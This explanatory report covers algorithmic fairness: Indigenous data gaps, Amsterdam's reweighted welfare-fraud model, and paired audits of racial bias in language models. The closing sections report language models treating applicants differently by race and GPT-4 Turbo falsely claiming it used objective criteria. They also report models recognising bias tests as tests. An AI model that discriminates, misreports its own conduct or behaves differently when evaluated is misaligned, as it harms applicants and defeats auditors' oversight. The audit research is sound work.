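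Both rules are more likely to identify people as Indigenous if they use services often. In hospital data, frequent users tend to be sicker, so Indigenous patients as a group can look less healthy than they are. A model trained on the data could then overstate the risk for a healthy Indigenous person. Analysts can check for this by comparing results under several rules, or by asking a sample of people how they identify.

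Errors may also repeat from one record to the next, for example when a clerk copies an old entry. Some changes between records aren't errors, because a person may learn about their ancestry as an adult or begin to feel safe disclosing it. The "ever" rule also overrides the choice of someone who has stopped disclosing their ancestry, which raises the question of who should decide how a government classifies them.

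### Small samples

If Indigenous people are 30,000 of a country's 1 million residents, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 60 of them. If 20% of those 60 have a given outcome, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Small samples also limited the tests of prison risk tools on Indigenous men.

Oversampling means deliberately selecting more people from a small group. With 1,000 Indigenous people and 1,000 others, the margin of error in the example falls to about 2.5 points. To calculate a national figure, the researcher gives each Indigenous respondent a weight of 30 and every other respondent a weight of 970, the number of residents each represents. If the outcome affects 20% of Indigenous people and 10% of others, the weighted average is 10.3%, while the unweighted average would be 15%.

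Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, explain that people need not have equal chances of selection as long as the researcher knows those chances. In practice, researchers often get this information from a census. If the census misses a quarter of Indigenous residents, a researcher who should give each Indigenous respondent a weight of 30 will use 22.5 instead. Anyone missing from the sampling list has no chance of selection.

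When it is impossible to find more people, statisticians can use a hierarchical model, which borrows information from other groups. Its basic formula is:

estimate = w × group mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of people sampled from the group, σ² is the variance between individuals, and τ² is the variance between the true means of different groups. As with a thin credit file, a small sample pulls the estimate towards the overall mean.

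Suppose an auditor measures a model's false positive rate. It is 10% overall, but the model wrongly flags 6 of the 25 people sampled from one iwi, or 24%. If τ is 3 percentage points and σ² is 0.09, then w = 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0036) = 0.2, and the estimate is:

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 10% = 12.8%

This caution reduces the risk of false alarms. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 25 would still show a rate of 24% or more about one time in 30. On average over many groups, the adjusted estimates are closer to the true rates than the unadjusted ones.

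But if the model does flag 24% of this iwi, the method has hidden most of the disparity, and an auditor who investigates only rates above 15% would take no action. If the sample had 400 people and the same raw rate, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 21.2%.

The auditor could instead pull the estimate towards the average for other iwi. If that average is 20%, the result is 20.8%. This makes sense if the iwi share something that affects the errors, such as long distances to services, but not if the cause is particular to one iwi, such as a local clinic that lost its records. Auditors should therefore publish the raw rate and its margin of error next to the adjusted figure.

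### Fairness as a dimension of statistical quality

An overall quality rating can hide a failure that affects one group. Stats NZ rated the 2018 data on languages "high" because English dominates the results, but rated the data on te reo Māori "poor". It also rated the ethnicity data "high", while the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel rated the data for individual groups "moderate".

Statistical agencies judge their methods by standards such as accuracy, timeliness and cost. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, propose adding fairness as a separate standard and considering how it interacts with the others. For example, a program that assigns people to occupations might be right for 98% of a majority that makes up 95% of the population, but for only 78% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy would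 be 97%, and the gap between the groups would be hidden unless the agency reported each group separately.

Schenk and Kern's proposal would also apply to the change in New Zealand's census. Annual administrative data would make the figures more timely, and a fairness standard would require Stats NZ to report whether the change had made them less accurate for Māori. Schenk and Kern also suggest using machine learning to search for badly served groups that nobody thought to check. They warn that administrative data can change over time even when the population doesn't. For instance, a rule change at a welfare office could remove many people from the records.

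Someone must still decide which groups to report and how large a gap is acceptable. The iwi that use iwi data are arguably best placed to decide whether the figures are good enough.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them. It goes further than ordinary privacy law, which mainly protects individuals. For example, if a health agency publishes anonymous figures showing that 30% of people in a small community have diabetes, an insurer could use them to charge everyone there more.

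The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, sets out four CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. First Nations in Canada use OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession matters because a community that physically holds its data can refuse a request, while one that only has a right to consultation may find out after someone has used the data. *Indigenous Data Rights As a Tool to Interrogate and Counter Algorithmic Bias* (Pawlick Potts, 2025) argues that communities can use OCAP to demand information about the data behind an AI system and so expose its biases.

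Māori researchers have extended these ideas from data to algorithms. In *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems*, O'Neale, Wilson and colleagues advise developers to involve the Māori communities that an algorithm will affect as early as possible, consider collective privacy, write tests for expected results, and give people a way to report faults. For the child protection model that New Zealand considered, following this advice would have meant agreeing with Māori on an acceptable false positive rate before scoring any children.

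### More data and more surveillance

Better coverage can work against the interests of the people covered, because officials can use the same linked records to count families or to select them for investigation. People who have had a child removed by the state, or fear it, therefore have a reason to avoid official forms.

Filling gaps from administrative records removes part of that choice, because people who don't return a census form can still be counted through their tax or medical records. According to Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, this happened most often in 2018 to Māori and Pacific people, who had no say in the decision. The 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel accepted advice that linking the records was lawful, but was unsure whether the public, and Māori in particular, had consented to it in any wider sense.

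Staying out of the count can also reduce a community's political power and services, because census figures help determine the number of Māori electorates and the distribution of health funding. A government could make being counted safer by prohibiting agencies from using statistical records in decisions about individuals. That protection depends on later governments keeping the law in place, which is one reason advocates want Indigenous organisations to hold the data.

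New Zealand has tried a form of shared control over Māori data through the Mana Ōrite agreement between Stats NZ and the Data Iwi Leaders Group. Stats NZ's *Census Release Of Iwi Data A Significant Resource For Te Whata* describes how they release iwi figures through Te Whata, a platform that Te Kāhui Raraunga developed. Iwi can use the resulting data, but Stats NZ still runs the census. The 2026 bill would only require Stats NZ to engage with Māori at least every three years, which the Green Party said was not a true partnership.

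Sharing control fully would be difficult. A person can belong to several iwi, which may disagree about a project, and someone who names no iwi may have nobody to represent them. An individual may also want to share data that their iwi wants to withhold. O'Neale and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot engage meaningfully with everyone and that engagement takes time and money from both sides. If the developer doesn't pay, the few Māori data specialists whom every agency wants to consult bear the cost.

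Control can also conflict with openness. Outsiders can check an algorithm more easily if its code and data are public, but then anyone can exploit that code and data. O'Neale and colleagues accept that a community may restrict access, and cite a licence used by Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, as a model. A community could let a chosen auditor test an algorithm on its data without releasing the data. The auditor would still need a large enough sample to detect a difference, so a small iwi might have to pool its data with other iwi. They would then have to agree on who may see the results.

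## A welfare model corrected by reweighing: Amsterdam

Reweighing gives some training records more weight than others to remove a statistical link between group and label. Amsterdam used it on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. In tests, reweighing nearly closed the gap between Dutch and foreign nationals in how often the model wrongly flagged them. But in a 2023 pilot with real applicants, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and the city abandoned Smart Check.

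A national scandal had made Amsterdam cautious. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) attributes the scandal partly to a discriminatory algorithm at the tax authority.

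### How Smart Check selected applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to an investigator. The investigator can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home, which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

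The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic origin. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature or pair of features and adds them up. Staff could therefore see, for example, how much an applicant's assets had raised the score.

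The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The training label, "investigation-worthy", came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city acknowledged that this label was open to interpretation, so it could carry the caseworkers' bias. The city had labels only for people caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training records were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the wider welfare population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

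The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### One model, four measures

Amsterdam gave the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports the model's results for different groups of applicants. Rotterdam, by contrast, had told them that it never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The table shows the results of Amsterdam's first model for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

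| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among people who did not need investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse by the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

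As with COMPAS, the measures disagree because the groups had different base rates, and a flag is more often correct in a group where more people are labelled as needing investigation. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigation. About 40% of non-Dutch applicants (17.68/43.88) therefore did not need investigation, and 60% did. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47% for Dutch applicants.

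The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that the main harm was an investigation without cause, and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered a measure of the model's efficiency that captures little of the effect on vulnerable groups. Supporters of the false discovery rate can reply that a flag should be equally likely to be correct for every group.

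The city's measure depends on the base rate as well as on the model's errors:

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and a model wrongly flags 20 people in each group. If 40 people in group A and 80 in group B have nothing wrong with their applications, the model wrongly flags 50% of them in group A and 25% in group B. The city's test would not detect this difference, because the false positive share is measured over everyone in the group and is 20% in both.

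But the false positive share is easier to measure than the false positive rate. The city can calculate the share from just the size of each group and the results of investigating the people it flagged. To calculate the rate, it must also know how many of the people it did not flag had sound applications, and it seldom investigates those people.

Dutch law permits a neutral method that particularly disadvantages an ethnic group only if the aim is legitimate and the method is suitable, proportionate and necessary. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, concludes that fairness metrics, which include the four measures above, can never replace a court's judgement of those questions.

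### Reweighing the records

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

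The city set out to correct only the bias by nationality. It used a method that the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders had proposed, which gives each training record this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has it. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 records, 600 for Western and 400 for non-Western nationals, and half of the records are labelled investigation-worthy.

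| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 250 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.20 | 300 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 350 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.35 = 0.86 | 300 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 250 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.80 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 150 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 1.33 | 200 |

Before weighting, 42% of Western and 63% of non-Western nationals in the training data are labelled investigation-worthy. After weighting, the share is 50% for both groups. During training, an error on a record with a weight of 1.33 counts as 1.33 errors. The labels and features stay the same, and the finished model does not need nationality as an input.

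Kamiran and Calders expected that if group and label were unrelated in the training data, the model's predictions would probably be unrelated to group too. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) explains that this holds only if the predictions are reasonably close to the truth, and that reweighing is meant to equalise flagging rates. Amsterdam instead used it to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of each group that is wrongly flagged. If a model flags 40% of each group, but a quarter of the flags are wrong in one group and half in the other, it wrongly flags 10% of the first group and 20% of the second.

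Reweighing also removes any link between group and label from the training data. If caseworkers had mislabelled many non-Western applicants, this would offset some of that measurement bias, but if the labels were accurate, it would make the model underestimate how many non-Western applications needed investigation and overestimate how many Western ones did.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated the case in which the labels are accurate. In one simulation, the minority was 20% of the population and had a medical condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%). Reweighing narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members.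 Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

A missed case in medicine can leave a patient without treatment, while in Amsterdam it would spare an applicant an investigation. Someone who receives too much welfare may have to repay it later, but the more immediate risk was that reweighing would lead to more unnecessary investigations of Western nationals.

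In the city's tests, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western nationals and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Lighthouse Reports also found a wider gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unequal treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women.

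### The pilot

In a pilot in mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. It also increased the number of investigations, and its flags were about as likely to be correct as the caseworkers' had been.

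Project staff asked for about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the project left this bias in place. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. In its Algorithm Register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, the city still says that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive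 characteristics.

### Why the gap reversed

One possible explanation is that the applicants differed from the people in the training data. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the case where only the groups' base rates change. It assumes that within each group, the mix of features stays the same among people with the outcome and among people without it. The model's false positive and false negative rates then stay the same, but its flagging rates, false discovery rates and false positive share can change because they depend on the base rates.

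A fall in base rates would explain the large number of wrong flags in Amsterdam, but probably not the reversal. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 14% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in data with the base rates calculated above. The false positive rate would then be 14/40 or 35% for non-Dutch applicants, and 14/53 or 26% for Dutch applicants. If only 7% of each group in the pilot needed investigation, the model would wrongly flag these shares:

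Non-Dutch applicants: 0.93 × 35% = 33%

Dutch applicants: 0.93 × 26% = 25%

Non-Dutch applicants would therefore fare worse, the opposite of what happened. For base rates alone to reverse the gap in this example, at least a quarter of non-Dutch applicants would have to warrant investigation, even if no Dutch applicants did. More likely, the applicants' features had also changed, or something else was wrong. The city could measure any such change by comparing the pilot applicants' features with those in the training data.

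Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible because so many more of the training records were investigation-worthy. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but its effect on the gap is less certain. Suppose the model wrongly flags 25 of 100 Dutch applicants and 20 of 100 others. If 10 of the wrongly flagged people in each group scored above 0.70, raising the threshold to 0.70 would remove the gap. If 15 and 8 did, it would widen the gap. The city could check this with the pilot data, because investigators had already checked everyone above the old threshold, including anyone who would be above a higher one.

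Reweighing may also have overcorrected. It made the model more likely to flag Western nationals, and this change could have been too large for a population in which nationality and errors were less closely linked. Running the first model on the pilot applications would help to test this, although the city would lack outcomes for some people whom only that model would flag. Overcorrection by nationality also does not readily explain why the gap between men and women reversed, because the city had not adjusted the weights by sex.

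In the pilot, both the model and the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. One possible reason is that the investigators, who decided whether each flag was right, judged similar applications differently depending on the applicant. If they accepted explanations more readily from women, for example, more flags on women would count as wrong, whether the model or a caseworker had made them. The pilot's outcomes are not enough to distinguish this from a real difference in errors. To do that, the city would need several investigators to assess the same applications independently, without seeing the applicant's sex or nationality.

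Finally, some of the differences may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be 22% in relative terms but only 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so chance could easily explain it. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of about 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. This test requires only the number of people in each group and the number wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports published counts by group but no margin of error for the differences.

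Investigating a random sample of applications, regardless of their scores, would have helped with most of these problems. It would have shown the true base rates and revealed errors among people whom neither caseworkers nor the model suspected, as random audits did in the US tax study.

Asiaee and Aryan also show how to estimate a new base rate before any outcomes are known. Suppose a model flags 60% of applications that need investigation and 20% of those that don't. If it flags 24% of new applications, the base rate p must satisfy:

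0.6 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.24

So p is 10%. The proposed method is to calculate p for each group and then set separate thresholds to keep flagging rates equal. Amsterdam could have used the first step as an early warning. Setting separate thresholds would be legally risky, since Dutch law generally prohibits using ethnic origin openly in such decisions. The method also fails if the applicants' features have changed in other ways.

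### Trade-offs that are not inevitable

Lighthouse Reports says that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition is "mathematically guaranteed" to increase it by another. This overstates the theorems from the COMPAS dispute, which generally rule out eliminating bias by every definition at once but still allow it to be reduced by all of them.

Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B need investigation. The city replaces model 1 with model 2.

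| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the group flagged | 60% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| False positive share | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 50% | 20% | 25% |

Model 2 narrows the gap on all four measures, although the base rates are the same, because it makes fewer mistakes. A developer who only reweights the same records has less room to improve, and in Amsterdam one gap grew as another closed. The gap between parents and others also grew because of this particular correction, and no theorem made that unavoidable. Better features or more reliable labels might have reduced several gaps at once.

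### Crime in Bristol and loans in Southern Europe

Two studies from 2026 give different impressions of how well such corrections work. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used public data from 34 wards in Bristol, England, to predict crimes per 1,000 residents. They compared the size of the model's errors in wards where a racial or religious group made up a high share of residents with those in wards where its share was low. They then tried four corrections: duplicating records from the smaller set of wards, blending records to create new ones, adding random noise, and reweighting.

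The researchers tested each correction on four types of model and four racial or religious groups, for 64 combinations in all. They counted a correction as effective if it reduced the gap in errors by more than 25%. When they trained the models on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on 2022, only 3 of the 64 combinations were effective. When they mixed all the years and held back a random fifth for testing, 6 were effective. Some corrections widened the gap. In one model, reweighting increased the gap between wards with high and low shares of Chinese residents from 14.5 to 20.3 crimes per 1,000.

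Bo and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to changes over time, including new rules for free school meals and the COVID-19 lockdowns. More than half of the features shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. This resembles one explanation for what happened in Amsterdam's pilot, and is a good reason to test a correction on data from a later year. But the difference between 3 and 6 successes is small, and the results on the random split varied considerably between runs.

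The Bristol study also doesn't directly test Amsterdam's method, because its version of reweighting gives more weight to the smaller set of wards but doesn't remove the link between group and label. In most wards fewer than 1% of residents were Chinese, compared with 7.6% in the Central ward, so the comparison for Chinese residents may largely reflect what is unusual about crime in a city centre.

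The lending study was more favourable. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. The models did not use sensitive characteristics, but logistic regression still approved a disadvantaged group, defined by both ethnicity and social position, at 67% of the rate for other applicants. Among people who would repay, members of this group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved. A neural network predicted default better (an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.734), but its approval ratio was lower, at 58%.

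Reweighing raised the ratio to 85% and reduced the AUC by 0.011. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second is right. It reached a ratio of 84% with an AUC of 0.765. Alcarva concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume.

This success is partly due to the choice of measure, because reweighing is designed to equalise selection rates and the approval ratio compares those rates. Amsterdam wanted to equalise wrongful flags instead. A higher ratio also doesn't show how many of the newly approved people would repay. The small loss of AUC is reassuring, but a lender would still need to check defaults near the new cutoff and repeat the test on later applicants.

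### Data rules in the EU AI Act

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, after Amsterdam's pilot had ended. According to the French financial supervisor ACPR (2026), the Act sets fairness requirements for high-risk systems and reaffirms that no AI system may discriminate. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits and creditworthiness. ACPR notes that older financial rules often protect customers by barring firms from lending or selling to them, while the AI Act places more emphasis on the harm of exclusion.

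The Act originally required developers of high-risk systems to use data that were relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers also had to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Smart Check's training data would clearly have been open to question under these rules, because they covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate and used labels that the city itself considered subjective. Reweighing by nationality would not have fixed either problem.

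The original Act also let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only when this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they had corrected the bias.

EU data protection law lists ethnic origin, but not nationality, as sensitive, so nationality is easier for a city to use. But it is a poor substitute for ethnic origin in a bias test. A Dutch citizen whose parents were born in Morocco counts as Dutch, even if caseworkers treat her as a foreigner. If the model wrongly flagged many people like her, those mistakes would count as errors against Dutch nationals, and reweighing to help non-Western nationals could make her more likely to be investigated.

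## Language models that judge applicants

Amsterdam could change the weights on the records used to train its model, but an employer or bank that asks a large language model to judge applicants has no such records to adjust. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word by training on a vast body of text, including news, government documents and internet forums. Nobody labelled that text to show who repaid a loan or did a job well.

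The user gives the model a prompt containing instructions and the application, and the model replies with a decision. Race can affect the reply through associations in the training text, for example if stories about a certain neighbourhood often mention debt. After this initial training, developers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which can weaken such associations or reverse their effect. The hospital algorithm improved when its developer changed the label from spending to a measure of health, but a language model has no single label to change.

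The applicants these models disadvantage differ from test to test. One small model favoured Black applicants in a hiring test but refused people from minority neighbourhoods more often in a mortgage test.

### The paired test

Researchers usually look for bias with a paired test. They give a model two applications identical except for one cue, such as the applicant's name, stated race or dialect, and compare the decisions. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to employers. In one with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

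Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave language models 24,024 such pairs, based on about 6,000 real job postings. Only pairs with different decisions reveal an effect of the name:

gap = (pairs where only the white name succeeds − pairs where only the Black name succeeds) / all pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, made different decisions in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the other name in 443. The gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should have split roughly evenly. Chance could not plausibly explain a split this uneven.

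A paired test comes close to measuring disparate treatment, but it can miss disparate impact. A model that rejects everyone with a gap in employment treats both members of each pair alike, even if such gaps are more common in one racial group. The test also does not measure accuracy. The race-blind lending model would pass any test that changed only the applicant's race, although it misjudged Black borrowers' risk.

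### The 2024 mortgage experiment

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in real US loan applications. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and other leading models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same application. Among applicants with low credit scores, the gap was 13.3 points. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average for Black applicants.

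*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025) estimates that a Black applicant would need a credit score about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval. An earlier version of the paper put the figure at about 120 points. The approval gap was 8.5 percentage points in both versions, so the change probably reflects a new estimate of how much a higher score raises the chance of approval.

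The researchers also found gaps when they removed an applicant's stated race and signalled it through names or cities, which matters because few lenders would tell a model an applicant's race. All eight models in the revised study showed similar patterns. In a separate set of real loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, so a difference in risk does not appear to justify the higher prices.

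Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the average approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate, it replied that it relied on objective criteria. Neither this reply nor the US lending law already in its training text was a reliable sign of how it would treat applications.

### Dialect as a cue

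An applicant's writing can also signal race. A dialect test presents the same content in two ways, such as "she is usually working" and its African American English equivalent, "she be working". In a 2024 study by Hofmann and others, cited by Keita and colleagues, models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that Hofmann and others also found that models responded more favorably when race was mentioned explicitly than when it was signaled indirectly. Training a model to avoid offensive answers about Black people may therefore leave its response to their dialect unchanged. A company that tests only names could miss this bias in a cover letter or a recorded interview.

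### Newer models in hiring

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models in all. The table shows five of them, with a positive number where the model favoured white names.

| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |

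None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. The researchers think developers' further training first overcorrected the bias and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after such training, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

The gap can also grow when hiring prompts include realistic context. In a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, interview rates under these conditions differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions against bias did not prevent the difference.

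Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions that signalled different genders and ethnic groups. All five gave men average estimates that were 1% to 3% higher, but the racial differences varied by model. When the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, GPT-3.5's estimates showed statistically significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups, while Llama's showed none.

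### Newer models in lending and public services

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found much larger gaps in mortgage lending. They used 8,373 real refused applications from mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or heavily Asian areas. They made a second version of each by replacing the area's share of minority residents and relative income with those of a nearby mostly white area. The incomes were closely matched but not identical, so income could explain a little of any difference.

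Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the applications in their original form and 34.0% when the area was mostly white. In the hiring test, this model had favoured Black names more than any other model did. A bank therefore cannot assume that a model that passed a test with one cue in one setting will treat people equally with a different cue in another.

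The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave more reasons for refusing people in minority areas. It gave an average of 3.5 reasons for Hispanic areas in New York and 2.6 for the white-area versions. An applicant who receives a longer list may think she has more to fix before applying again. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history, which the prompt did not contain, in 53% of refusals for Black areas in Georgia and 46% for the matched white areas.

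All four models were small. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also did not use the format that most of the models were trained on, which could have changed the results.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five larger and more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, consumer lending and emergency triage, where patients are ranked by how urgently they need care. They varied only the names and found no statistically significant gap in any of 36 planned comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. The models rated candidates with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

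Triage is the closest of these tasks to a public service, and there is little evidence on language models that assess claims for welfare or housing. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2026 study by Lukk on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some minorities when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage, but only for hiring were their data precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

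### Do paired tests predict real decisions?

None of these audits followed real applicants through a company's hiring or lending process, so nobody has shown how well the results predict what happens there. A human reviewer might correct the model's errors or add to them.

Models can also identify requests that test them for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications with names from different racial groups, the models ranked them equal every time. Shown these requests in a later session and asked what they were for, the models described a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But the models also ranked candidates equal when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may have tied the applications simply because they were otherwise identical. The researchers then hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality. Models described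 only 2% of these requests as bias tests, and the ranking results come from this version.

A small gap in scores can also matter more when few people succeed. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is 0.04 standard deviations higher, about the size of the rating advantage for Black candidates. If an employer shortlists half of the lower-scoring group, it will shortlist 51.6% of the other, a rate about 3% higher. If it shortlists only 1% of the lower-scoring group, it will shortlist about 1.11% of the other, a rate 11% higher.

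The order in which candidates are listed can matter as much as their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, candidates at the top of a list gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest racial difference. If an employer's software lists applicants in the order they applied, people who hear about jobs late could lose out, and a test that shuffles the order would not reveal this.

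### Indigenous names, languages and stereotypes

The audits by Gao, Agarwal and Vohra have no Indigenous comparison group. Keita and colleagues included Native American versions of each CV, with names and affiliations meant to signal the group. On average, these versions and the white versions ranked lowest for estimated salary. But when asked to identify the group, four models recognised only 48% of the Native American versions, compared with at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions.

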